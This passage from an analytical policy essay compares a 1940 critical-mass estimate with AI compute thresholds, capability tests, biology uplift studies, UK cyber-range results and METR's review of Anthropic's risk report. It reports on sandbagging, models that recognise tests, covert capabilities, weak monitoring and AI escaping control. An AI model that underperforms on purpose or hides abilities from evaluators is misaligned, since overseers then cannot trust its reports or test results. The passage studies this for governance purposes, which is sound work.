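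According to the library, Stalin promptly set one up, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it unclear whether he ever saw the letter. Flerov did not leave war service for full-time nuclear research until 1943, and Stalin also had spies, so the silence may have had little effect on Soviet policy. Even so, the silence allowed Flerov, with only a library and no help from spies, to detect a closely guarded wartime project.

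Flerov was right about Britain and America but wrong about Germany. Peierls's survey of German journals came closer to the truth because he checked who was publishing as well as what they were publishing on, and most of the leading physicists were still publishing. American physicists could not have kept their journals looking as normal. Smyth reports that so many of them had gone into war work that papers almost stopped reaching Breit's committee. The journals would therefore have looked empty even if Breit had approved every harmless article he received.

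Germany, the country that mattered most, seems never to have made Flerov's inference, or at least never acted on it. Hiding the programme's existence therefore worked during the war, though partly because German intelligence was poor.

### Whom to trust with the method

Frisch and Peierls, who had written the memorandum, were the first people the British government kept at a distance from its secret. Officials barred them from the MAUD Committee as refugees, even though Peierls had been naturalised in February 1940. Excluding them could not protect an idea they already knew, but it could do some harm, because they knew better than anyone which of their inputs were guesses. They advised the committee anyway, so the rule probably only inconvenienced it and perhaps delayed it a little.

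It also did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a fellow refugee whom Peierls had recruited himself. Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany and had fled from the Gestapo. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that, once he was doing nuclear weapons research in England, he let a German Communist leader know he had information for the Soviet Union. He went on spying in America. The Soviet Union received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two spies and copied it for its first test, in August 1949. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists that the design was not an American trick. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they did so from decrypted Soviet messages.

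Nobody can say exactly how much time this saved. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the spies probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without them. The Americans gave away some of the method themselves. Five days after Hiroshima they published Smyth's history, which left out the most technical secrets but showed the scale of the effort and some of the approaches that might work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this outline fairly harmless. The historian Michael Gordin sides with Groves's critics, who thought knowing the general course of the American programme would save a rival a good deal of time.

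A stricter rule against refugees would have kept out Fuchs, but also Frisch, Peierls, Fermi, Szilard and Teller, and without them there might have been no secret worth stealing. The project needed scarce people quickly, and several agencies divided the job of watching them, so some secrets leaked. Simple, abstract ideas are the easiest for a spy to carry away, and the memorandum's central idea was very simple. AI companies face the same worry. But Frisch and Peierls had asked for secrecy against Germany, and there is no sign that their idea ever reached Germany from Britain.

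### Keeping the reasons secret

In October 1941 Roosevelt agreed to confine discussion of atomic policy to six people: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush and Conant, two of the few people who could question the programme, were also responsible for its research.

Congress funded the bomb project without knowing what it was for. According to a review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Wellerstein can only guess why Roosevelt wanted so much secrecy so early. The review suggests that money was almost certainly one reason, because Congress would not have funded an untested weapon that eventually cost $2 billion. Harry Truman had looked into rumours of the project as a senator, but he did not learn what it was until 12 days after he became president. By then, Stalin knew more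 about it than he did. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. One of Groves's reasons for releasing Smyth's history lends this some support: he thought uncontrolled disclosures might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

There was good reason to keep Congress out, because an open budget debate would have revealed to Germany that the programme existed and roughly how large it was. But the need to hide the method and the programme's existence does not explain why nobody independent could examine the evidence for the policy, above all the evidence about Germany. That evidence changed a great deal while spending rose. Joseph Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

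A few trusted outsiders, sworn to secrecy, could have reviewed the intelligence on Germany every six months without seeing any bomb drawings. A senator could have learned in 1944 that German physicists were years behind without learning anything about how to build a bomb. The reviewers might well have told Roosevelt to continue for reasons other than Germany, but he would have had to state those reasons to them.

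## Training-compute thresholds in law and how well they track danger

Compute thresholds are the closest thing in AI law to a critical mass, since each is a single number with different rules above and below it. The two that matter most in December 2026 are the European Union's 10²⁵ operations of training compute and the 10²⁶ used by California and New York, neither of which comes from a calculation of where danger begins.

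### The figures and their legal effect

The EU's AI Act, in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, treats a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since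 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

A second, much lower European figure, 10²³ operations, helps decide which models count as general-purpose. Critics had complained that the Act's definition was vague, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission responded with this figure.

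President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold remains in state law.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found from internal use of its models.

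New York's RAISE Act now has the same compute and revenue figures, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

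Congress has passed nothing comparable. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, also set the threshold at 10²⁶. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two rival bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

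| Rule | Training compute | What follows above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, reduce risk and report | Applies since August 2025 |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publication and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
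| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Publication and incident reports, with audits for larger companies | Since revised, not law |

### What the numbers stand in for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations to "capture the most advanced models", which at the time came from a handful of companies. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the initial threshold should change with the technology.

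California's threshold is more closely tied to training spending. An earlier bill, SB 1047, combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Supporters of a later bill, SB 53, said in an analysis published by the California Legislature that 10²⁶ operations would cover only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

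The compute thresholds in force work much like a tax office's policy of auditing every company above a certain turnover. The policy sends inspectors where the most money is, without implying that fraud begins at that turnover. California's legislators came close to admitting this about compute thresholds when they wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

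Frisch and Peierls estimated a critical mass of about a pound, which experiments could show to be wrong. But a compute threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models can only become outdated. If people treat it as a sign of danger, it becomes an estimate of where danger begins, and the phrase "systemic risk" encourages them to do so.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act went furthest towards a true threshold estimate. It required the regulator to set a threshold that covered the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and left out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allowed the regulator only to raise it. A regulator who found that dangerous models were appearing at 10²⁵ operations would have had to ask Congress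 to lower the threshold.

### How well compute tracks ability

No other known measure of a model's ability is available as early as training compute, because a developer has to plan and pay for the computation before training starts. But compute tracks ability only on average and within a given period, while a legal threshold applies to particular models for years.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ soon covered more than a few models. In *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025), LexisNexis cited the research institute Epoch AI in noting that several flagship systems had already crossed it. By June that year, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. These counts are estimates because leading developers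 rarely publish how much computation they used.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, always set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover about 15 new models a year, with little change from year to year. Such a threshold would suit a law meant to cover the most advanced models, but would be much less suitable for a law about danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon could still do so after a competitor trained a bigger one.

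Capable models have also appeared below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European figure, to train V3, which it released in December 2024. R1, which it built on V3 and released a month later, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Neither the presumption in Article 51 nor the American threshold would have covered R1. The Commission could still have designated it, but California has no equivalent power. According to the California State Assembly, the state's legislators considered covering some models below the compute threshold but dropped the idea to address opponents' concerns.

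R1 owed much of its ability to better training methods, which weaken any fixed threshold because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs, also weakens it. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the law usually counts only that fraction. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original RAISE Act addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended definition, which follows California's, has no such clause.

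The European rules deal with distillation a little better. They count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which should include producing the larger model's outputs. They still appear to leave out the computation that trained the larger model, which is where most of the smaller model's ability came from.

None of these laws counts the computation used to run a model after deployment. A developer can get better answers without more training compute by letting a model work longer on a problem, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. The Californian and New York definitions count compute used for training and later modifications, while the European one counts compute used to improve a model before deployment. A company with many chips can therefore get more out of a model below the threshold than a company with few chips can get out of the same model, although the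 law treats both cases the same.

Compute still has some use as an indicator, but its errors are mostly in one direction. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is very likely to be among the more capable ones of its time, though a model trained with fewer may be too.

### A seventy-fold error in compute

If a compute threshold were off by about seventyfold, as the memorandum's estimate was, the effects would depend on how fast training runs grow.

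Suppose that models become dangerous at 7 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute and a legislature sets its threshold at 10²⁵, seventy times too low. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ operations in roughly two and a half to three years. If growth had slowed to a doubling each year, this would take about six years. Until then, the leading companies would file reports on models that are not yet dangerous. Afterward, the reports on their newest models would be useful, although smaller developers would still be reporting on harmless ones.

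If the error is reversed, so that danger begins at 10²⁵ and the legal threshold is 7 × 10²⁶, the leading companies can train dangerous models for about three years without any legal duty. After that, their largest models cross the threshold and the law applies to them. Companies further behind can go on training models between the two figures, with no legal duty, for as long as the law stays the same.

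The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to about a year and a half of growth in training compute, which is less time than legislatures often take to pass a law.

The amount of training computation at which a model becomes dangerous probably changes over time, unlike a critical mass, though the example so far has treated it as fixed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which comes to a factor of 64 over four years. If that rate continued and applied to dangerous abilities, a threshold that was exactly right when it became law would be about as wrong four years later as Frisch and Peierls's estimate was in 1940. The error would also be in the worse direction, because dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

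The danger point could also move up. The European Commission mentions that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. If companies fixed their software faster, a model that was dangerous to them one year might be only a nuisance two years later. But nobody has measured this effect well enough to say how much it would offset the downward movement.

The procedure for changing a threshold therefore matters more than the threshold itself. Europe's is the quickest on paper, since the Commission can amend the threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. The July FRONTIER Act provided for a review every two years.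 Between reviews, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow at least sixteenfold at Epoch AI's rate.

### The argument of 2024

In the 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail. Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were regularly beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers were getting big improvements from better data and from techniques applied after training. Hooker also saw little evidence for the particular numbers governments had chosen. If a government insisted on using compute, Hooker recommended that it at least update the threshold as the field changed and combine it with other measures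 of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. They favored compute for practical reasons. A regulator can know how much will be used before training begins and can have an outsider check the amount. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies and universities.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both rejected compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is, but they differed on whether a filter that misses some dangerous models is still worth having. The answer depends on what other tools a government has. In 2024 most governments had no other way to find out that a large model was being trained, so Heim and Koessler had the stronger practical case.

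Later events have supported Hooker's view of the technology. Models that reason at length before answering spread from late 2024, and they relied on the kind of improvement that training compute measures badly. With R1, a company then got close to the leaders while using less training compute than the European threshold.

Legislators mostly followed Heim and Koessler. The state laws use compute to select developers, then leave the larger ones to define and test for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. None of the laws adopted the moving threshold that Hooker wanted. Instead, their drafters added tests of company size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one.

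Revenue thresholds also have a gap, because a laboratory with rich investors and no customers can train a frontier model and still count as small. An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, relied on revenue alone. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before selling anything. The July FRONTIER Act closed the loophole by applying basic duties to any developer that crossed the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, and by basing heavier duties on AI spending as well as revenue.

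### What specialists made of it

Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists about thresholds in autumn 2024, soon after those two papers. Of the 379 people invited, 268 came from an expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Just under a third of the respondents who gave a country were in the United States. The 13 questions covered what thresholds should be like, who should set them, how to justify them and what should happen when a model exceeds one. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

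| Statement about training compute | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It should not be used alone to identify unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| A company above a threshold should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| A company above a threshold should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| A threshold should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |
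| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

No other statement in the survey divided respondents more than this one, which averaged 0.28. By comparison, the idea of having capability thresholds averaged 1.13. Respondents were also unusually unsure how many compute thresholds there should be, and more than one in eight answered "I don't know" when asked about having at least two.

Support for compute as a first filter came almost entirely from outside industry. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on that statement, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies may object because the extra scrutiny would fall on them, or because they know best how loosely compute and ability are related. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only about a fifth of its respondents came from the private sector.

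A public consultation alongside the survey drew 45 participants. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted it to complement other thresholds. Only three thought it sufficient on its own, and four strongly opposed using it. One participant warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure".

The results are weak evidence for or against any particular threshold, since nobody asked respondents about 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. They are also two years old and predate R1.

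### The price of a wrong number

A threshold that is seventy times too low does little harm to the companies it catches if the requirements and penalties are as light as the American ones. A company whose harmless model crosses the American line has to publish some documents and answer some letters. If it is large, it also has to write a safety framework, which most leading developers had done before any law required it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as large. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million after that, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment.

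A low threshold may do more harm to the regulator than to developers, because the regulator has to read what developers send. Someone with 200 reports on harmless models could easily overlook the one that matters. That is a reason to require very little at a low threshold, perhaps only a notice that training has taken place, and more at a higher one.

For a duty to report, setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents with models below the threshold, so the state might not learn of a dangerous model until it has hurt someone. American legislators still erred on the high side, understandably, because they could not have passed the bill otherwise. Before SB 53 became law, California raised the revenue figure for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for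 independent audits.

The balance changes if a compute threshold determines whether a company may release a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release and the government require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities or inputs grow. If compute determined which models needed approval, setting the threshold seventy times too low could hold back hundreds of useful models and give the affected companies good reason to fight the whole system. Setting it seventy times too high would allow dangerous models to be released without approval, and customers might take the absence of a review as a sign of safety.

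A heavy penalty for crossing a threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just under it. They can distil a larger model, or use less compute in training and more when the model runs. Many would redesign a model to avoid waiting months for a licence, though few would do so to avoid a form and a possible fine of $1 million. Relying more heavily on training compute in law would therefore make it a worse guide to ability. The SAFE draft partly avoids this problem because government evaluators inside the companies would test the models directly. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at Epoch AI's rate the largest training runs would grow at least eightfold in that time.

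## How tests place an AI model above or below a capability threshold

Testing a model directly is a better guide to its danger than measuring the computation used to build it. But evaluators can't test for a catastrophe, so they have to test for an ability that might lead to one. Every step in linking the test result to the harm can introduce errors.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

A capability threshold starts with a harm that people fear, such as criminals shutting down hospitals by breaking into their computers. The developer describes a model ability that would make the harm much more likely. Evaluators then design a test of that ability, and someone decides from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

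Applying a threshold's description to a model takes a lot of judgement. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. The definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for how good the defences must be, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same results meet it.

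A threshold may also describe the wrong ability. A criminal may not need a new kind of attack to shut down a hospital that runs old software with well-known flaws. A threshold set at inventing new attacks would then be too high, because a much weaker model would already be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds can miss how people would use a system after its release, and describes outcome-based thresholds as a possible remedy. To use one, a developer names an intolerable outcome, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could make any of those scenarios possible. This method focuses on the harm, but it covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of.

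The test also introduces its own errors. Evaluators cannot let a model attack real hospitals, so they use simulated networks and sets of practice problems. A model may have seen the answers to these problems in training, which evaluators call contamination. When Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better on it than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so contamination cannot explain all of Astra's ability.

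Someone then has to decide from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to do this. Before OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it reported only that it could not rule out that level. This is much weaker than finding that the model has the ability. A company that acts on the weaker finding will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it would sometimes release a dangerous one if it waited for proof.

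Frisch and Peierls also reasoned in steps, from the fission cross-section to the critical mass to a bomb. But Peierls's formula connected the first two, so a better measurement of the cross-section gave a better estimate of the critical mass. No formula converts a score on a hacking test into a number of hospitals shut down, so evaluators can improve the test a great deal and still know little more about the harm.

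### What failing or passing a test proves

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Suppose it succeeds at a task one time in twenty. If its attempts are independent, it will fail twelve in a row slightly more than half the time, and an evaluator who stops there may report that it cannot do the task. An attacker who has the model try a hundred times will almost certainly get at least one success.

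The evaluator may also have failed to get the model's best performance. A better prompt, more time, better tools or a skilled human partner can all raise a score, so a test result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Underestimating ability is dangerous when testing against a safety threshold, because the evaluator may place a model below the threshold when it belongs above it.

A model might even do badly on a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. Physicists in 1940 did not have this problem with uranium, because it did not behave differently when they measured it.

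Passing a test proves that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test, but not that anyone will come to harm. A criminal has to want to use the model, choose a target and avoid being caught, and some crimes also require manual skill. A model that answers every question in a biology exam may be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Uplift studies address part of this problem by measuring how much better people do with a model than without one.

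### Uplift studies in biology

Two uplift studies from February 2026 had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets the experts had attempted.

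Even the low end of that interval is a large effect. The measured effect may also understate how much the models could help, because models working alone often did better than the novices using them, and some participants would apparently have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together made up one workflow. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the workflow, against 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

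So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers therefore also pooled the results of the separate tasks, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. They did this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. They had registered the trial before it began, and had registered the plan for the main statistics before they knew who was in which group.

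The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval is just below the lower end of Zhang's. But the two studies measured different things, and a developer whose threshold was "significant help to a novice" could have cited one to place a model above the threshold and the other to place it below. The laboratory trial deserves more weight on the question of harm, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory work. However, its results were out of date when they appeared, because it tested the models of mid-2025 and developers had since released better ones. A trial that takes eight weeks to run, and longer to plan and analyse, will always have this problem.

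Newer results may be more worrying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". The reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not give the number of participants, the comparison group or the size of the effect. Amodei was defending his company's safety record at the time, so the remark is little more than a reason to want the results published.

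### The British cyber tests

Evaluators can repeat a cyber test within days of getting a new model, and the results have changed fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

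The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. On 1 December the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the range.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
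|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete successes | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run.

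Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic protections, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, like that of an attacker already inside the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked recent security updates.

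Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access or human partner, and a small network offers fewer ways in than a large one. Thesis9 reports that the institute therefore calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

The setup error weakens the result most, because it leaves open whether the models could have got in from outside. It weakens the comparison between models much less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the newer models must have become much better at something. An error that affects every model equally can undermine a claim about whether a model is above a threshold and still leave evidence about which model is closer to it.

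The institute judged that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, especially the part about carrying out a new attack given only a general goal. That seems right, because both models did original research into the network's security instead of relying on known methods, something the institute had not seen in its ranges before. It is more debatable whether a network that nobody is guarding counts as well defended, but OpenAI's definition does not mention guards.

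The institute says it cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can say how many times better the models became between April and November, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It had expected the new range to last much longer and has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. Once models beat a range every time, it can also no longer be used to compare them. METR has the same difficulty with tests of how well models do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this ability is getting harder to measure.

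### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Misalignment is much harder to test for than the ability to break into a network, because a break-in either works or does not. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and it may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

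METR reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

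If Anthropic's methods would have produced a low risk estimate even if the risk were high, their result adds very little evidence that the risk is low. The case for low risk then depends almost entirely on the models' limited abilities, which evaluators measure with tests that give only a lower bound. Those limits will also become less reassuring as the models improve, perhaps within months.

METR's review was fairly light. METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and lacked the wider access it later had for other work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

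In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict about a different danger, that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. The MAUD Committee's conclusion was also right despite a poor estimate, but American scientists could at least check the figure in its secret report.

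Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

### Earlier warning signs

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but models that beat it arrived within months. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

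Clymer and colleagues therefore describe their own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and want developers to be ready before a model reaches them. A developer reaches one of these thresholds when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking things that are easier to measure, such as how much code the agents write and how long a task they can complete.

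Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes dividing a dangerous ability into the smaller skills that a model would need first. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, calls these precursory capabilities. To deceive its testers reliably, for example, a model would presumably have to recognise when it was being tested. Apollo Research would arrange such skills on a scale from basic to almost dangerous, and developers could attach a safeguard to each. A developer that found one of the skills in a model would tell a government institute immediately, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert each other.

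This is a form of staged commitment, because an early sign would call for a modest response. There is also some evidence that partial progress gives useful warning. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in the institute's April tests, but it got halfway through the steps on average, a sign that a complete success might not be far off.

The proposal depends on knowing which skills are necessary. Frisch and Peierls thought only Clusius's method would work, so they advised Britain to keep track of him. A spy who followed this advice could have watched him for the whole war and missed a plant that used another method. Similarly, a model might reach a dangerous ability by a route that the scale doesn't include.

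The Decoder reports that the institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Developers train models for those general skills, so an alarm based on them would go off for almost every new model. Apollo Research's scale would work best for skills with few ordinary uses, and there may not be many such skills.

### Can the error be put as a multiple?

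We can say that the critical-mass estimate was wrong by a factor of 77 because both the estimate and the true value are in kilograms. Some measures of AI ability also let us compare results as multiples. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, uses a scale on which a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, and reports a margin of error. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1.

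The size of the multiple depends heavily on the tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside AI evaluator Irregular, gives success rates for two of the models that the British institute tested. The last column shows the increases calculated from those rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% | 10 times |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
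| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra is 2.4 to 10 times better than its predecessor, but it is no better on the hardest problems. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and its predecessor never did. The difficulty labels don't help much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "Hard" problems than on the "Easy" ones, although that could be chance.

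The two biology studies disagree by a similar amount. Their central estimates of how much a model helps a novice, 4.16 and 1.4, differ by a factor of about three, and the top of the higher interval is about nine times the bottom of the lower one. Errors of this size in measured ability are much smaller than the error in the memorandum. But an estimate of the danger could be wrong by far more, because nobody has a figure for how much the danger of a biological attack rises when novices become three times as accurate.

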